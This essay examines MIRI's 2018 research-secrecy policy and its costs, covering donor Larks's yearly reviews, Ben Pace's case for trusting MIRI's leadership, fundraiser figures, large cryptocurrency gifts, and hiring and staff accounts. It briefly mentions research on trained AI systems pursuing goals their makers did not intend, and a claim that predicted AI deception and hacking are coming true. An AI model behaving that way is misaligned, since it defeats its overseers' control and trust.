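MIRI's supporters could argue that the last row has the ratio backwards. A group making no progress has no dangerous results to hide, so perhaps productive groups choose secrecy more often. If 20 productive groups and 10 unproductive ones adopt the policy, learning that a group has adopted it raises the chance that the group is productive to 67 percent.

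It is hard to say which version fits MIRI. It chose secrecy two years after publishing its best-known result and one year after a very successful fundraiser, so it doesn't look like a group covering up a collapse. But most of its reasons for secrecy didn't depend on the new research being good. A donor could reasonably treat the policy as close to neutral evidence, and one who had thought MIRI 80 percent likely to be productive because of its earlier papers would then still think so.

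So a donor doesn't have to stop giving on the basis of this arithmetic. But Larks could also give to other groups, whose work he could read. Suppose he was 90 percent sure that one of them was productive and 50 percent sure that MIRI was. To justify choosing MIRI, he would need to think that its research, if productive, did 1.8 times as much good per dollar. If he was only 25 percent sure about MIRI, the figure would be 3.6. He considered MIRI unusually hard to replace, so 1.8 might have been defensible, but 3.6 is a lot to claim for research that nobody outside MIRI has seen.

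The ratio in the last row also depends on what donors do. As long as secrecy loses a group donations, few groups will adopt it just to hide their failures. Once donors regularly fund groups that publish nothing, groups with nothing to publish can comfortably adopt secrecy too, and it becomes a worse sign. Larks seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote about the "risk of abuse", which could worry even a donor who trusts MIRI completely.

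A policy that silences everyone also prevents the donor from learning over time. Without it, two silent years in a row would lower the donor's estimate from 50 percent to about 6 percent, while two years of good papers would raise it to about 94 percent. Under the policy, the estimate stays at 50 percent however long the donor waits and however well or badly the research goes.

### The decision in 2018

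Larks wrote that he had consistently donated to MIRI because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but that he could not "in good faith" do so that year because of its lack of disclosure. He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other organisation he reviewed, except perhaps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

MIRI's finances were a weaker reason for Larks to stop donating than its secrecy. MIRI had about eighteen months of expenses in reserve and expected to spend around $4.8 million in 2019. Larks thought a year's reserves should normally be enough. A commenter replied that a charity with twelve months of reserves and one fundraiser a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks agreed that eighteen months, about what MIRI had in 2018, might be more reasonable, and he used that figure in his later reviews.

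His second worry about reserves was that a charity with plenty of money was more likely to "go rogue", because it had less need to convince donors of its value. This matters more for a secretive organisation. MIRI's donors could no longer check its research, and its savings meant it could manage for a while without their approval.

He gave some of his money instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which he had reviewed in detail for the first time. He was impressed by how much its researchers had published and how good the work was. He also gave to GCRI again and planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. He was torn about Ought, a new group studying how to break hard questions into easier ones, but decided it needed the money slightly less than others did.

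### Ways to fund work that donors can't read

Larks thought donors had options between blind trust and refusal. In 2018 he discussed three ways someone might safely fund secret research, and his plan to pay for past work suggests a fourth.

The simplest option was to leave secret research to people of impeccable moral character, whose principles a donor understood and trusted. Larks did not think MIRI's staff met this standard, and said he would say the same of many other organisations. Oliver Habryka evidently disagreed, since he vouched for the integrity of MIRI's core staff a few months later. But even if Habryka was right, the staff's integrity would rule out only dishonest reasons for MIRI's silence.

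Larks's second idea was more promising. Major donors could read the secret work as insiders and confirm that it deserved support. Small donors could then rely on their approval, or MIRI could decide that it no longer needed small donors. Larks wrote that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping that secret from him too, which was perhaps reassuring evidence that it could keep secrets.

An insider's approval is useful to other donors only if they know what it is based on. Open Philanthropy was the obvious insider to vouch for MIRI, but it never said whether its committee had read the private research. Donors would have learned more from one public sentence saying that a named, competent person had read the work and found it promising than they did from the size of the grant. That sentence need not have revealed any dangerous ideas.

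The insider would also have to judge the work well. An insider who gets only a talk and a few conversations may not know much more than outsiders do, as Open Philanthropy found with logical induction in 2016. Insiders also have reasons to be generous, because a funder who has already spent millions on a project will be reluctant to announce that it is worthless. Small donors would want a reviewer who gained nothing by approving the work and who was willing to say publicly when they no longer approved of it.

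Open Philanthropy's usual limit on its share of a charity's budget made the problem worse. Larks had long disliked this practice because it leaves other donors to provide the rest, and each of them has to investigate the charity. With MIRI, Open Philanthropy was the best-informed funder, yet it was asking other donors to cover around 40 percent of the budget when they could not investigate most of the research.

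His third suggestion, more of a hope, was that MIRI's employees might leak news of any wrongdoing but keep dangerous ideas to themselves. This might deter fraud, but it would do little about honest failure, because employees who are merely disappointed with the research have no wrongdoing to report. It also works badly if staff don't know what their colleagues are doing, as Jessica Taylor remembered from her time at MIRI. Quiet resignations can be a better signal, and in his later reviews Larks began asking organisations whether anyone significant had joined or left. He found them much more willing to tell him about arrivals than departures.

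The fourth possibility is to pay for research after seeing the results. Larks disliked the usual practice of paying in advance for research that may produce nothing. He wanted to reward people for good work they had already done, without making them apply. He compared this to impact certificates, which let people who have done useful work sell the credit for it to a later donor. Investors can then fund the work in advance and hope to be repaid.

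Payment after results protects a donor from charlatans, but the payments have to be large. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of success. Whoever advances the money breaks even on average only if a success earns $1 million. If the project is secret and a successful result has only an even chance of becoming public, the reward has to double to $2 million.

Paying researchers only when they reveal results also gives them a strong reason to reveal them, the same danger that worried Larks about refusing to pay. A donor could reduce the temptation by promising to pay just as much for a result released safely ten years later, or by letting a trusted insider decide on the reward in private. But MIRI had given no date for releasing anything, and its engineers needed salaries in the meantime. This approach is much better suited to an independent researcher who posts work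 online than to an organisation with a payroll of several million dollars.

### Judging only what is public

When Larks repeated his objections in 2019, a researcher whose work MIRI funded replied that it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but that this was no reason to disqualify it for having a nondisclosure policy. A donor can assess the public work whether or not the organisation also does private work. The researcher compared this to judging charities by their spending on management. Donors would prefer that none of their money went on overheads, but a charity with high overheads may still do more good than one with low overheads.

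This is a good answer to anyone who would refuse on principle to fund a group that keeps secrets. MIRI did have public work to assess. In 2019 Larks reviewed a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some from other organisations, and called it excellent. It describes how training an AI system might produce one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its makers intended. He also reviewed Vanessa Kosoy's paper on a learning system that lets a human step in before it does something irreversible. Kosoy proved a limit on how much worse than ideal such a system would perform, but Larks found the proof hard to follow and wasn't sure how tight the limit was.

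Kosoy was one of several MIRI-funded researchers who worked publicly. She was a research associate, not an employee, and was "not privy to its internal operation or secrets". The researcher who replied to Larks also published nearly everything, and avoided any line of research that seemed likely to increase the danger from AI. Soares had argued that avoiding such ideas might cause MIRI to miss most of the insights it was looking for. The public researchers evidently still found things to work on, though nobody could say what they might have found otherwise.

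The rule helps MIRI less than it might seem to, because Larks was comparing output with cost. By his figures, MIRI spent $6 million in 2019 and he reviewed two of its papers. CHAI spent $2 million and he reviewed six of its works, which he said were only the most relevant. That is $3 million per MIRI paper and about $330,000 per CHAI work. Counting papers is crude, since one important result can be worth dozens of minor ones. But if the private research counts for nothing, each of MIRI's public papers would have to be about nine times as valuable as one of CHAI's to justify the same donation.

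The comparison with overheads is also imperfect. A charity's accountants and managers help it do the work that donors can see. MIRI's secret research was a separate product that used most of the money, and it may have contributed very little to the public papers. A donor who admired those papers could often support similar work more directly. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, has also funded Kosoy.

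### The reviews of 2019, 2020 and 2021

Larks did not change his mind about MIRI over the next three years. The table gives his estimates of MIRI's finances and the groups he said he would support.

| Review | MIRI's budget for the next year | Cash and pledges | Runway | Where Larks planned to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $4.8M | – | 1.5 years | CHAI, GCRI, individual researchers |
| 2019 | $6.8M | $9.35M | 1.4 years | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, Long-Term Future Fund |
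| 2020 | $6.5M | $13.4M | 2.1 years | CHAI, Long-Term Future Fund, probably BERI |
| 2021 | $6M | $30M | about 5 years | Long-Term Future Fund |

In 2019 he repeated his decision almost word for word. He still mentioned MIRI's large budget but no longer its reserves, which had fallen just below his new limit of eighteen months. He also gave to CHAI that year, although it had more than two years of runway. So large reserves alone did not stop him from giving to a group whose research he could read and admire.

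Larks also treated GCRI differently that year. It had planned to expand but had published less than before, and he gave anyway in case this was just bad timing. He said he would definitely want to see more the following year, and in 2020 he did not choose GCRI. He could take a chance on GCRI because its publications would soon show him how the year had gone, but he could not have checked a similar gift to MIRI this way because its research was undisclosed.

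MIRI had reported that its research went more slowly than expected in 2019. Larks gave this little weight because he thought such reports mostly reflected how optimistic or "salesy" an organisation was. That is a sensible way to treat good news from a charity asking for money, but bad news deserves more attention because the charity has a reason to leave it out. MIRI's report was one of the few public clues to the state of its private research, and a year later it turned out to have been right.

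Larks said his opinion of the policy had otherwise not changed significantly, though he added that secrecy had probably made MIRI more isolated from academic philosophers. One reader wrote a long defence of trusting MIRI, but Larks did not adopt that view in his later reviews.

Larks changed his mind about relying on other people's judgement. In 2018 he had preferred to choose for himself where his money went. From 2019 he gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, because it could find small projects that he had no practical way to support. In April 2020 the fund gave $100,000 to MIRI, so a little of his money may have ended up there. That December he wrote that he would prefer the fund not to support organisations large enough to run their own fundraising campaigns, since individual donors could evaluate those themselves. He didn't name MIRI, which was large enough to raise its own money but very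 hard for individual donors to evaluate.

The 2020 review was more sympathetic. Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have "good people and a good track record", and that the small amount of research it released was strong. He singled out Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals for building safe AI, along with work by Garrabrant and Demski on agents and probability. But he could not support a large organisation that had gone many years without giving donors "tangible evidence".

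Shortly after Larks published this, MIRI announced that its main private research had largely failed, so the news played no part in his decision. On Christmas Day he added a note to his review linking to the announcement and saying he had not had time to absorb it.

By the next review, Larks had taken the secret programme's failure into account, but it did not significantly change his opinion because he had never given MIRI much credit for that work. This consistency kept him from funding research that didn't work. He would also have missed a success, because he would have given MIRI no credit for results it kept private.

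MIRI hardly needed Larks's donations by then, since large gifts of cryptocurrency had left it with about $30 million, and it wasn't holding a fundraiser. Larks warned readers in 2021 that he now had many conflicts of interest, some of which he couldn't disclose, and that his choices were not recommendations. He wrote that many of the groups that did the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others did not disclose enough for him to evaluate them.

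Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year even though he thought its public disclosure had been weak, because what its managers had told him privately was "adequate". So he was willing to support a group that kept things from the public if it showed him enough to judge it.

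## Individual donors who relied on trust in the leadership

Some of MIRI's individual supporters trusted its leadership and didn't ask for evidence, even in private. Ben Pace made the fullest case for relying on this trust in a reply to Larks's 2019 review. He had endorsed donating to MIRI for several years and still did.

### Pace's case for trusting MIRI

Pace could follow the reasoning that had led MIRI's leaders to work on alignment, and he thought it was coherent and sensible. He also gave them credit for working out that AI might threaten humanity's survival. He therefore expected them to be doing sensible things in the areas he understood less well. He had never based his support on MIRI's technical papers. He found them individually interesting but mostly very confusing, and he couldn't see the broader picture.

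He didn't rely on outside experts either. He thought academia was terribly slow and confused about the problem, and he doubted that researchers would ever call for their own field to stop. Companies rarely argue that they should close while they are making money, and he thought AI researchers were no more likely to oppose their own work while it was going well. A few people, such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with MIRI's ideas. Apart from them, he thought outsiders had checked MIRI's work about as little when it was open as they did in 2019.

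*Embedded Agency*, then about a year old, gave Pace his first real sense of what the technical research was about. He decided that he had wasted most of the time he spent trying to follow the earlier work, and that MIRI had quite possibly wasted its time trying to explain it. He remembered its researchers writing many formal papers for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference in case a field suddenly formed around them, but hardly anyone read or used the papers. He didn't mind if MIRI again explained little for three or four years, as long as it eventually produced some progress and a good explanation.

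Larks had suspected that a group might keep quiet because it had nothing to show. Pace answered that MIRI had been just as cautious when it did have something, spending almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction. That is a fair reply to the claim that MIRI invented the policy as a cover, but it is little help in judging whether the research after 2018 was succeeding.

### Choosing a problem and solving it

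Pace inferred that people who had chosen the right problem would also work on it well. This has some merit, since both tasks require careful reasoning with little feedback, and a group whose public essays were muddled would probably do muddled research. But while someone can choose a problem well by argument alone, solving it also requires that a solution exists, that it is within reach, and that the chosen approach leads to it. Even very good reasoners often can't tell in advance whether these conditions hold.

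The mathematician David Hilbert is a useful comparison. Few people have had better judgement about which mathematical problems matter, and mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century on the open problems he presented in 1900. In the 1920s he led an effort to prove, by strictly finite methods, that mathematics contains no contradictions. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that this effort could not succeed in the form Hilbert intended, so a donor who trusted Hilbert's judgement would have funded the search for a proof that doesn't exist. Gödel worked in Vienna, outside Hilbert's circle in Göttingen, and he could find the obstacle because Hilbert had said publicly what he was trying to prove.

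MIRI's founders initially misjudged what to work on, at least by their own later standards. In 2000 they set out to build a self-improving AI, and later settled on the mathematics of making such a system safe. They deserve credit for changing course, but a donor who trusted them in 2000 would have funded the earlier plan.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who stressed that he was giving only his own opinion, later wrote that MIRI's core predictions about how AI systems would go wrong, including deception and hacking, were coming true. He also wrote that a research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, "didn't pan out" but was absolutely the right bet.

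A bet can be right and still lose, but a donor needs some idea of the odds to call it right, and Pace doesn't give any. Daniel Dewey had at least put the odds for agent foundations at about 10 percent before asking whether Open Philanthropy should pay for it. "They are probably doing something sensible" is compatible with a 50 percent or a 1 percent chance of success, and the difference matters a great deal at MIRI's budget.

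### How much checking secrecy removed

If hardly anyone checked MIRI's work when it was public, donors lost little when it became private. One commenter objected that Open Philanthropy had asked people to evaluate the work and had then given MIRI a substantial sum because of logical induction. Pace agreed, but recalled that Open Philanthropy's earlier reviewers had thought the research pretty terrible. He also said that Open Philanthropy's support had never been a major factor in his own opinion.

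I think the commenter had the better of this exchange.

There were few reviews, but they first limited funding from MIRI's largest institutional donor and later helped to increase it. Other donors used the reviews, though Pace may not have.

He also thought that outside criticism could hardly have become more negative. Christiano and Dai were already saying that they didn't see why the work would succeed, and Pace thought it unlikely that they could ever prove it would fail. But even without proof, a donor has reason to think less of the research's chances if two able people have engaged with it and still can't see how it would help. With published research, the donor can ask them again after the next paper, but the private programme wasn't publishing papers.

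The amount of checking before 2018 is also not a good guide to how much there would have been afterwards if MIRI had published, because the new work might have had more readers. More people were working on AI safety each year. MIRI's older results were proofs that few outsiders had the background or patience to follow, whereas the new programme included software experiments, some of which other engineers could perhaps have rerun.

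Pace had his own reservations about the secrecy, which he called "pretty bad from the perspective of public discourse". He wrote that people worried about catastrophic risks were noticing all the true and important reasons for secrecy but weren't planning for how public discussion would work once they stopped saying what they thought. He expected this to prevent some surprisingly good things from happening and to damage long-term coordination.

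In a separate discussion about CFAR, he used "research debt", a term from Christopher Olah, for what researchers accumulate when they press ahead without explaining their ideas well enough for others to build on. Adapting a rule about software from the investor Paul Graham, he said a group should take on as much of this debt as it can, and no more. He guessed that a group should plan on about five years at most before it comes back with something others can use. He thought MIRI had done this several times and intended to do it again.

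In the same discussion he wrote that accountability is often one of the main ways researchers find out for themselves whether what they have learned is true. He was talking about CFAR, but the point also applies to MIRI, and it means secrecy does more harm than his reply to Larks suggests. A donor who completely trusts MIRI's leaders should still want someone to check their research, because the leaders need to know whether it is working.

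### Gloomy reports and cheerful ones

Without papers, Pace depended on MIRI's yearly accounts of its progress and a few written results. He was reassured when MIRI admitted slow progress in its 2019 fundraising post. Without that admission, he wrote, he would have had to act as though the large part of MIRI doing undisclosed research didn't exist, with a serious risk of hearing after five years that "we've increasingly realised this research is doomed".

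Larks had discounted the same report as mostly a sign of how "salesy" an organisation is. Pace replied that a cheerful report would have worried him more.

Bad news can be more informative than good news, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 organisations are candid, the other 50 always sound cheerful, and half the projects in each group are going well. The 25 candid organisations with failing projects write gloomy reports, and the other 75 organisations write cheerful ones. Of those 75, 50 have projects that are going well. A cheerful report therefore raises the chance that a project is going well from 50 percent to 67 percent, while a gloomy report lowers it to zero.

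Larks could say that some organisations always sound gloomy. Suppose 20 of the 100 do, while 40 are candid and 40 always sound cheerful. After a gloomy report, the chance that the project is going well is then 25 percent. That is still a larger change than a cheerful report produces.

His objection also applies better to comparisons between organisations than to one organisation followed over time. If MIRI is habitually modest, it was presumably modest last year too, and a donor can check whether its tone has changed. MIRI's old forecasts and self-assigned grades gave donors some idea of how it described a bad year. Pace, who had been reading its reports for years, was better placed to notice a change than someone comparing a dozen groups each December.

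Pace considered whether MIRI was "playing one level higher" by sounding modest in order to seem honest, but he thought its leaders cared too much about saying literally true things to do that. Sounding modest could also have reduced donations, and they were asking for $1 million in the same post.

A report of this kind is much less useful for judging a particular result. According to Pace, the older problem Soares said he had solved was the original version of "tiling agents", which concerns how an agent can trust a successor it builds. In its appeal, MIRI (2018) called his paper on the subject "forthcoming" and implied that it was a bigger result than the ones it was then releasing. A year later, Pace noted that Soares had not published it. Pace was sure Soares was telling the truth, but allowed that the solution might have turned out less useful than MIRI hoped. Nobody outside MIRI could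 say how much less useful it might be. Pace said he would be sad if MIRI didn't write up a few clear results like this one over the next few years.

### Following someone who has checked

Pace at least used his own judgement of MIRI's leaders, but donors who don't know them, or can't follow the arguments, have to rely on someone else's. In another LessWrong discussion, a supporter of MIRI and a sceptic argued about whether this can work when so few people are checking.

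The supporter thought donors should often fund things whose results they can see for themselves, or rely on people they trust who have looked. The supporter called a version of this the "generalized MIRI donor strategy", in which donors find people who seem to want to solve the problem and have produced some work the donors can evaluate, then give them enough money to stop worrying about how their work looks to funders.

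The sceptic asked what percentage of donors to AI alignment could evaluate any of the work. Evaluating it took a lot of effort even for people who could, and the sceptic didn't understand much of what researchers posted, or couldn't find the motivation to study it. A donor who isn't an expert would have to choose advisers by how impressive they seem, which is hardly better than choosing charities that way. The strategy might also encourage researchers to produce whatever typical donors can evaluate, and to put effort into looking well motivated.

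The supporter accepted most of this and advised donors to lower their expectations. Donors could talk to people and notice who left them with better ideas, see whose worldview made correct predictions, or work on a project together. People eventually learn to imitate any single sign of good thinking, so a donor needs several and will still make mistakes. The supporter didn't think relying on professional grantmakers was an easy solution either, because choosing an evaluator is about as hard as choosing a charity, and people have more reason to deceive someone who gives out grants.

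This is reasonable advice for someone who lives near the researchers and has years to spend on it, but not for most donors. Another problem, which the supporter conceded, is that someone who is one of the only people checking might not have strong reasons to donate at all. The reasoning seems to be that a donor who thinks as many others do is in effect choosing for all of them, while a lone checker decides only where their own money goes.

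The sceptic's last objection was more personal. If a researcher turned out to be a bad choice, the sceptic would feel duped or embarrassed, and it was much easier to donate to an evaluator and make it their problem. I suspect this is common, and it may also explain some of the demand for reviews like Larks's. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* referred readers interested in AI to Larks, and told those who only wanted his favourites to search the page for "conclusions". Larks had put his own choices in a cipher to discourage this. Anyone who did copy him that year would have passed over MIRI, so relying on trust can also lead donors away from a secretive group.

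This kind of trust is also hard for a new group to earn. One aspiring alignment researcher was "pretty skeptical" of people who did private research and posted nothing, unless they had already produced good alignment work. The researcher made an exception for MIRI because it had explained its reasons in detail and earned trust through its past research. By this standard, a new group should publish good work before donors fund it to do private research.

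### The yearly fundraisers

MIRI's yearly fundraisers are the nearest thing to a public measure of how ordinary donors reacted. The 2018 drive raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to its fundraiser page (MIRI, 2018), well above the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million. MIRI had already raised about $4.3 million that year, and the targets were the additional amounts it needed to cover its central and highest estimates of ordinary spending in 2019.

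The table compares that drive with the ones before and after it. The 2018 figure is the slightly higher count from MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The figures for the other years come from MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) and *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*.

| Drive | Raised | Donors | Highest target | Share in cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $1.25M | 66% |
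| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | $1.2M | about 6% |
| 2019 | $601,120 | over 259 | $1M | – |

The total fell by three quarters in two years. The policy began midway through that period, but most of the fall has other explanations.

The number of donors barely changed between 2017 and 2018. Gifts in cryptocurrency fell from about $1.65 million to under $60,000, a drop slightly larger than the decline in total donations. Gifts in ordinary money rose from about $850,000 to about $895,000, but fell by about a fifth if donation matches are excluded. A group of poker players paid their $300,000 match in cryptocurrency in 2017, while most of the $229,000 in the equivalent 2018 match must have come as ordinary money.

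The 2018 drive was a poor test because the policy was only a few days old when it opened. One of its matching campaigns, run by a company called WeTrust, overlapped with the announcement. WeTrust's method rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. In its basic form, it squares the sum of the donations' square roots, and a matching pool pays the difference between that total and the donations. Four people who give $1 each produce a total of $16, whereas one person who gives $4 produces $4. MIRI attracted 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the next charity, and received over 91 percent of the pool. It evidently still had plenty of keen small donors that week, though some may not have read the announcement.

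By the end of 2019, donors had had a year to consider MIRI's nondisclosure policy. That year's fundraiser fell well short of its $1 million goal. But matching money had made up about 37 percent of the 2018 total, so donors' own gifts in 2018 came to about $600,000. In 2019 Facebook matched $45,915, and MIRI didn't say how much employers matched. If employers matched about as much as the year before, donors' own gifts were roughly $490,000, a much smaller fall than the drop in the total raised. Donor numbers are harder to compare, because MIRI had many more anonymous donors in 2019 and counted them all as one.

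MIRI offered eight possible causes, including nondisclosure, and said it didn't know how much each had contributed. Several donors had told its head of growth, Colm Ó Riain, that they disagreed with the policy, or that without more published research they couldn't compare MIRI with other charities. So the policy cost MIRI some donations. Other donors told MIRI they were waiting for the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, to recover. Recent changes to American tax law had altered when and how much people gave, and some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs to donate had left them to work on the problems directly. Some supporters may also have thought that MIRI, with its much larger budget, no longer needed their money.

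Chance also played a part, because in most years the total depended heavily on one to four large donors, many of whom gave only once or sporadically. In 2017 Vitalik Buterin and Christian Calderon together gave more than $1.1 million, while in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. MIRI's list doesn't include the possibility that donors gave less because they had read its own admission of slow progress.

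Separating the policy's effect from these other influences would require following the same donors over several years, or comparing MIRI with similar groups that kept publishing. Even a large effect on these donors would have changed MIRI's finances little. The 2018 drive supplied less than a fifth of what MIRI raised that year, and Open Philanthropy's February 2020 grant was almost thirteen times what the 2019 drive raised.

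### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

On 13 May 2021, MIRI announced two gifts totaling almost $20 million, nearly five times what the three fundraisers had brought in. About five months earlier, it had reported that its main private research had largely failed. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) doesn't mention the failure.

The larger gift came from the anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017. The donor sent 3,001 MKR, a token that gives its holders a say in running the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, and MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of this each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 would become available in 2025.

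The only condition MIRI described concerned timing. This condition would keep MIRI from spending the money too quickly and guarantee some income for years, but MIRI didn't have to publish anything or meet any research goal to receive the later instalments. The donor could have made each year's money depend on a favourable report from a reviewer with access to the secret research, but either didn't want such a check or thought MIRI's leaders didn't need one.

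Buterin made a surprise gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement. A commenter under the forum post *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* listed other large donations he made around that time, including $330 million to an anti-ageing charity and $1 billion to a fund for Covid relief in India, though those two gifts were mostly in newer cryptocurrencies whose prices immediately fell. MIRI's gift was small by comparison, so it isn't strong evidence that Buterin had looked closely at its research.

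The announcement doesn't include either donor's reasons. Both had supported MIRI before the policy, and evidently neither the secrecy nor the failure put them off. They may have trusted its leaders much as Pace did, or admired their candour about the failure. They were also much richer than before. The 64 donations in the 2018 WeTrust campaign came to about 148 ether, and MIRI valued everything it received from the campaign, including matching funds, at just over $31,000. At the ether price when Buterin made his gift, the same 148 ether would have been worth about $616,000, more than the whole 2019 fundraiser.

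MIRI didn't ask the public for money again until 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, individual supporters gave $1,802,437, and matching brought the total to $3,409,437, its best result ever. MIRI's strategy had changed significantly by then, so it wasn't asking these donors to trust it with the same kind of research.

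## What secrecy cost recruits, staff and outside researchers

Four of the five drawbacks that Soares predicted in 2018 concerned people rather than money: the recruits MIRI might miss, the outside researchers it would stop helping, the critics it would stop hearing from, and its own staff. MIRI published no figures on these effects, so the evidence is mostly individual accounts. Some describe MIRI before the policy, and others describe it after the main private programme had failed.

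### Hiring for work that MIRI could not describe

MIRI needed engineers for the private programme, so Soares used part of his announcement to recruit them. He wanted programmers as good as Google's best but did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. MIRI had previously insisted that recruits share its researchers' taste in problems very closely, and it now relaxed this somewhat. Recruits still had to move to Berkeley for a project whose technical details MIRI would not publish.

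MIRI tried to make up for this through personal contact. Candidates could talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting. He mostly worked on the private research, and told readers of an online forum that he couldn't answer many questions about it. Promising candidates could also attend a residential workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of thinking tools and discussion about AI at a house in Bodega Bay, California. There were about nine workshops a year, with around fifteen participants each. They began in February 2018, nine months before MIRI announced its policy, but Soares listed them among the ways he hoped to offset the damage to recruitment.

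*AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* is the logician Arthur Milchior's account of applying to MIRI in 2019. He applied after Yudkowsky shared an appeal from Shlegeris for software engineers. He took an online quiz, had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, and spent two days on a programming task, for which MIRI paid him the highest wage he had ever earned. MIRI then paid for him to attend a workshop in California. When he left the workshop, he still had no idea what he would do if MIRI hired him.

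Secrecy explains only part of this confusion. Milchior had also skimmed MIRI's published papers and couldn't imagine how anyone would start to implement them. He doubted that AI was as dangerous as MIRI believed, and by the end he was so sure he would be rejected that he thought asking about the job would be in bad taste. Still, most employers would have told him what the job was before he applied.

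Milchior's main complaint was that the workshop was also a job interview. In one exercise, participants worked on a personal problem, and his was that he needed a job. In another, called circling, people sat in a group and described their current feelings, which he had to do in front of staff who might influence the hiring decision. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop. Shlegeris agreed that the arrangement was awkward and said he wished he knew how to do it better. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to join immediately, and the workshop had confirmed this. He also thought Milchior had misinterpreted several people. Milchior accepted that he might have, and said he was glad he had gone.

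Ben Pace, one of the commenters, thought that both sides learned more from several days together than they would from a two-hour interview. Meeting for that long is especially useful when the employer is secretive, because candidates who can't read the research can at least get to know the researchers. It is also an expensive substitute for a published paper, which can reach another thousand readers at no extra cost.

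MIRI still grew quickly in these years and attracted engineers such as Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer. Nobody measured how many good candidates never applied, and people who ignore a vague job advertisement rarely write about it.

A second applicant had a worse experience, but poor administration probably explains most of it. Viktoriya, in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, recalled that Shlegeris rejected her after the quiz but suggested tasks that might change his mind. According to her earlier post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, she completed eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for checking proofs, and he told her he was impressed. He later wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact, but nobody contacted her. A former staff member replied that MIRI had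 a system for tracking applications but that nobody checked whether applicants were being missed.

That could happen at a charity that publishes everything. But Viktoriya also pointed out that newcomers who can't read an organisation's research will judge it by whatever else they can find, such as its website. Parts of MIRI's website were years out of date. When it wanted Haskell programmers, people could find this out on Twitter or Reddit but not on its careers page. She suspected that MIRI had simply stopped needing programmers, which would fit with its announcement in December of that year that the research they were hired for had largely failed.

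### What outside researchers lost

Soares called the lost collaboration a real drawback, but the outsiders who had engaged most with MIRI's ideas seem to have kept some contact. In 2019 Pace's impression was that MIRI's core researchers still discussed Paul Christiano's approach with him as much as before, which had never been very much. Pace was sorry that Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong could not engage with the new research, and said he was open to hearing that people at other labs had lost more. Pace was himself an outsider and had no record of how often these conversations took place.

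Armstrong continued to get comments from MIRI. In the newsletter that reported on its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI included anonymous notes by its researchers on other people's recent work. One note suggested that a decision theory Armstrong had called a hack might be more elegant than he suggested. Another said that an example of his didn't add much to existing ones. MIRI could give such comments without revealing its private research, which Armstrong could not comment on in return.

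Secrecy can also lead two groups to do the same work. Soares had acknowledged that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to find it independently. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue about Kwa's year at MIRI from September 2022, gives a possible example. Kwa joined partly because he thought Soares might understand some ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting. He found that the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, was already thinking about them. It is unclear how much time either group would have saved by sharing its work.

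The paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted is some evidence against Larks's suggestion that secrecy had probably isolated MIRI from academic philosophers. An exchange in 2019, a year after the announcement, is also evidence against it. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a critique of functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory, and MIRI's Abram Demski replied to a draft.

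But both cases concern MIRI's older, public research, and the journal paper may have resulted partly from contacts that MIRI made before 2018. Larks offered his remark only as a guess. A fair test would compare how often philosophers cited or visited MIRI before and after the policy.

### Secrets between colleagues

The best-known first-hand account of secrecy inside MIRI is Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, published in 2021, though she left in 2017, before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy. Taylor recalled a rule against asking colleagues about their projects. She also wrote that people discouraged her from writing a blog post on when AGI might arrive, because they thought a real conversation about the question would make AGI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous the forecasts were.

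Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in October 2017. She attributed it partly to spending more than a year among people who encouraged her to think that a blog post could help destroy the world, and she also mentioned using psychedelic drugs. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that she had left out the influence of a social circle outside MIRI, though he admitted he lacked hard evidence for some of his account. Taylor answered him in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards*. The exchange doesn't establish how much MIRI's secrecy contributed to her crisis. Taylor wrote that she didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or academia.

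Readers also argued in the replies about the rule against asking questions. One thought it was self-defeating, because MIRI wanted people who understood alignment to be as productive as possible, and researchers work better if they can talk without seeking permission. Another answered that armies and intelligence agencies normally share a secret only with those who need it, because even trustworthy people sometimes let one slip.

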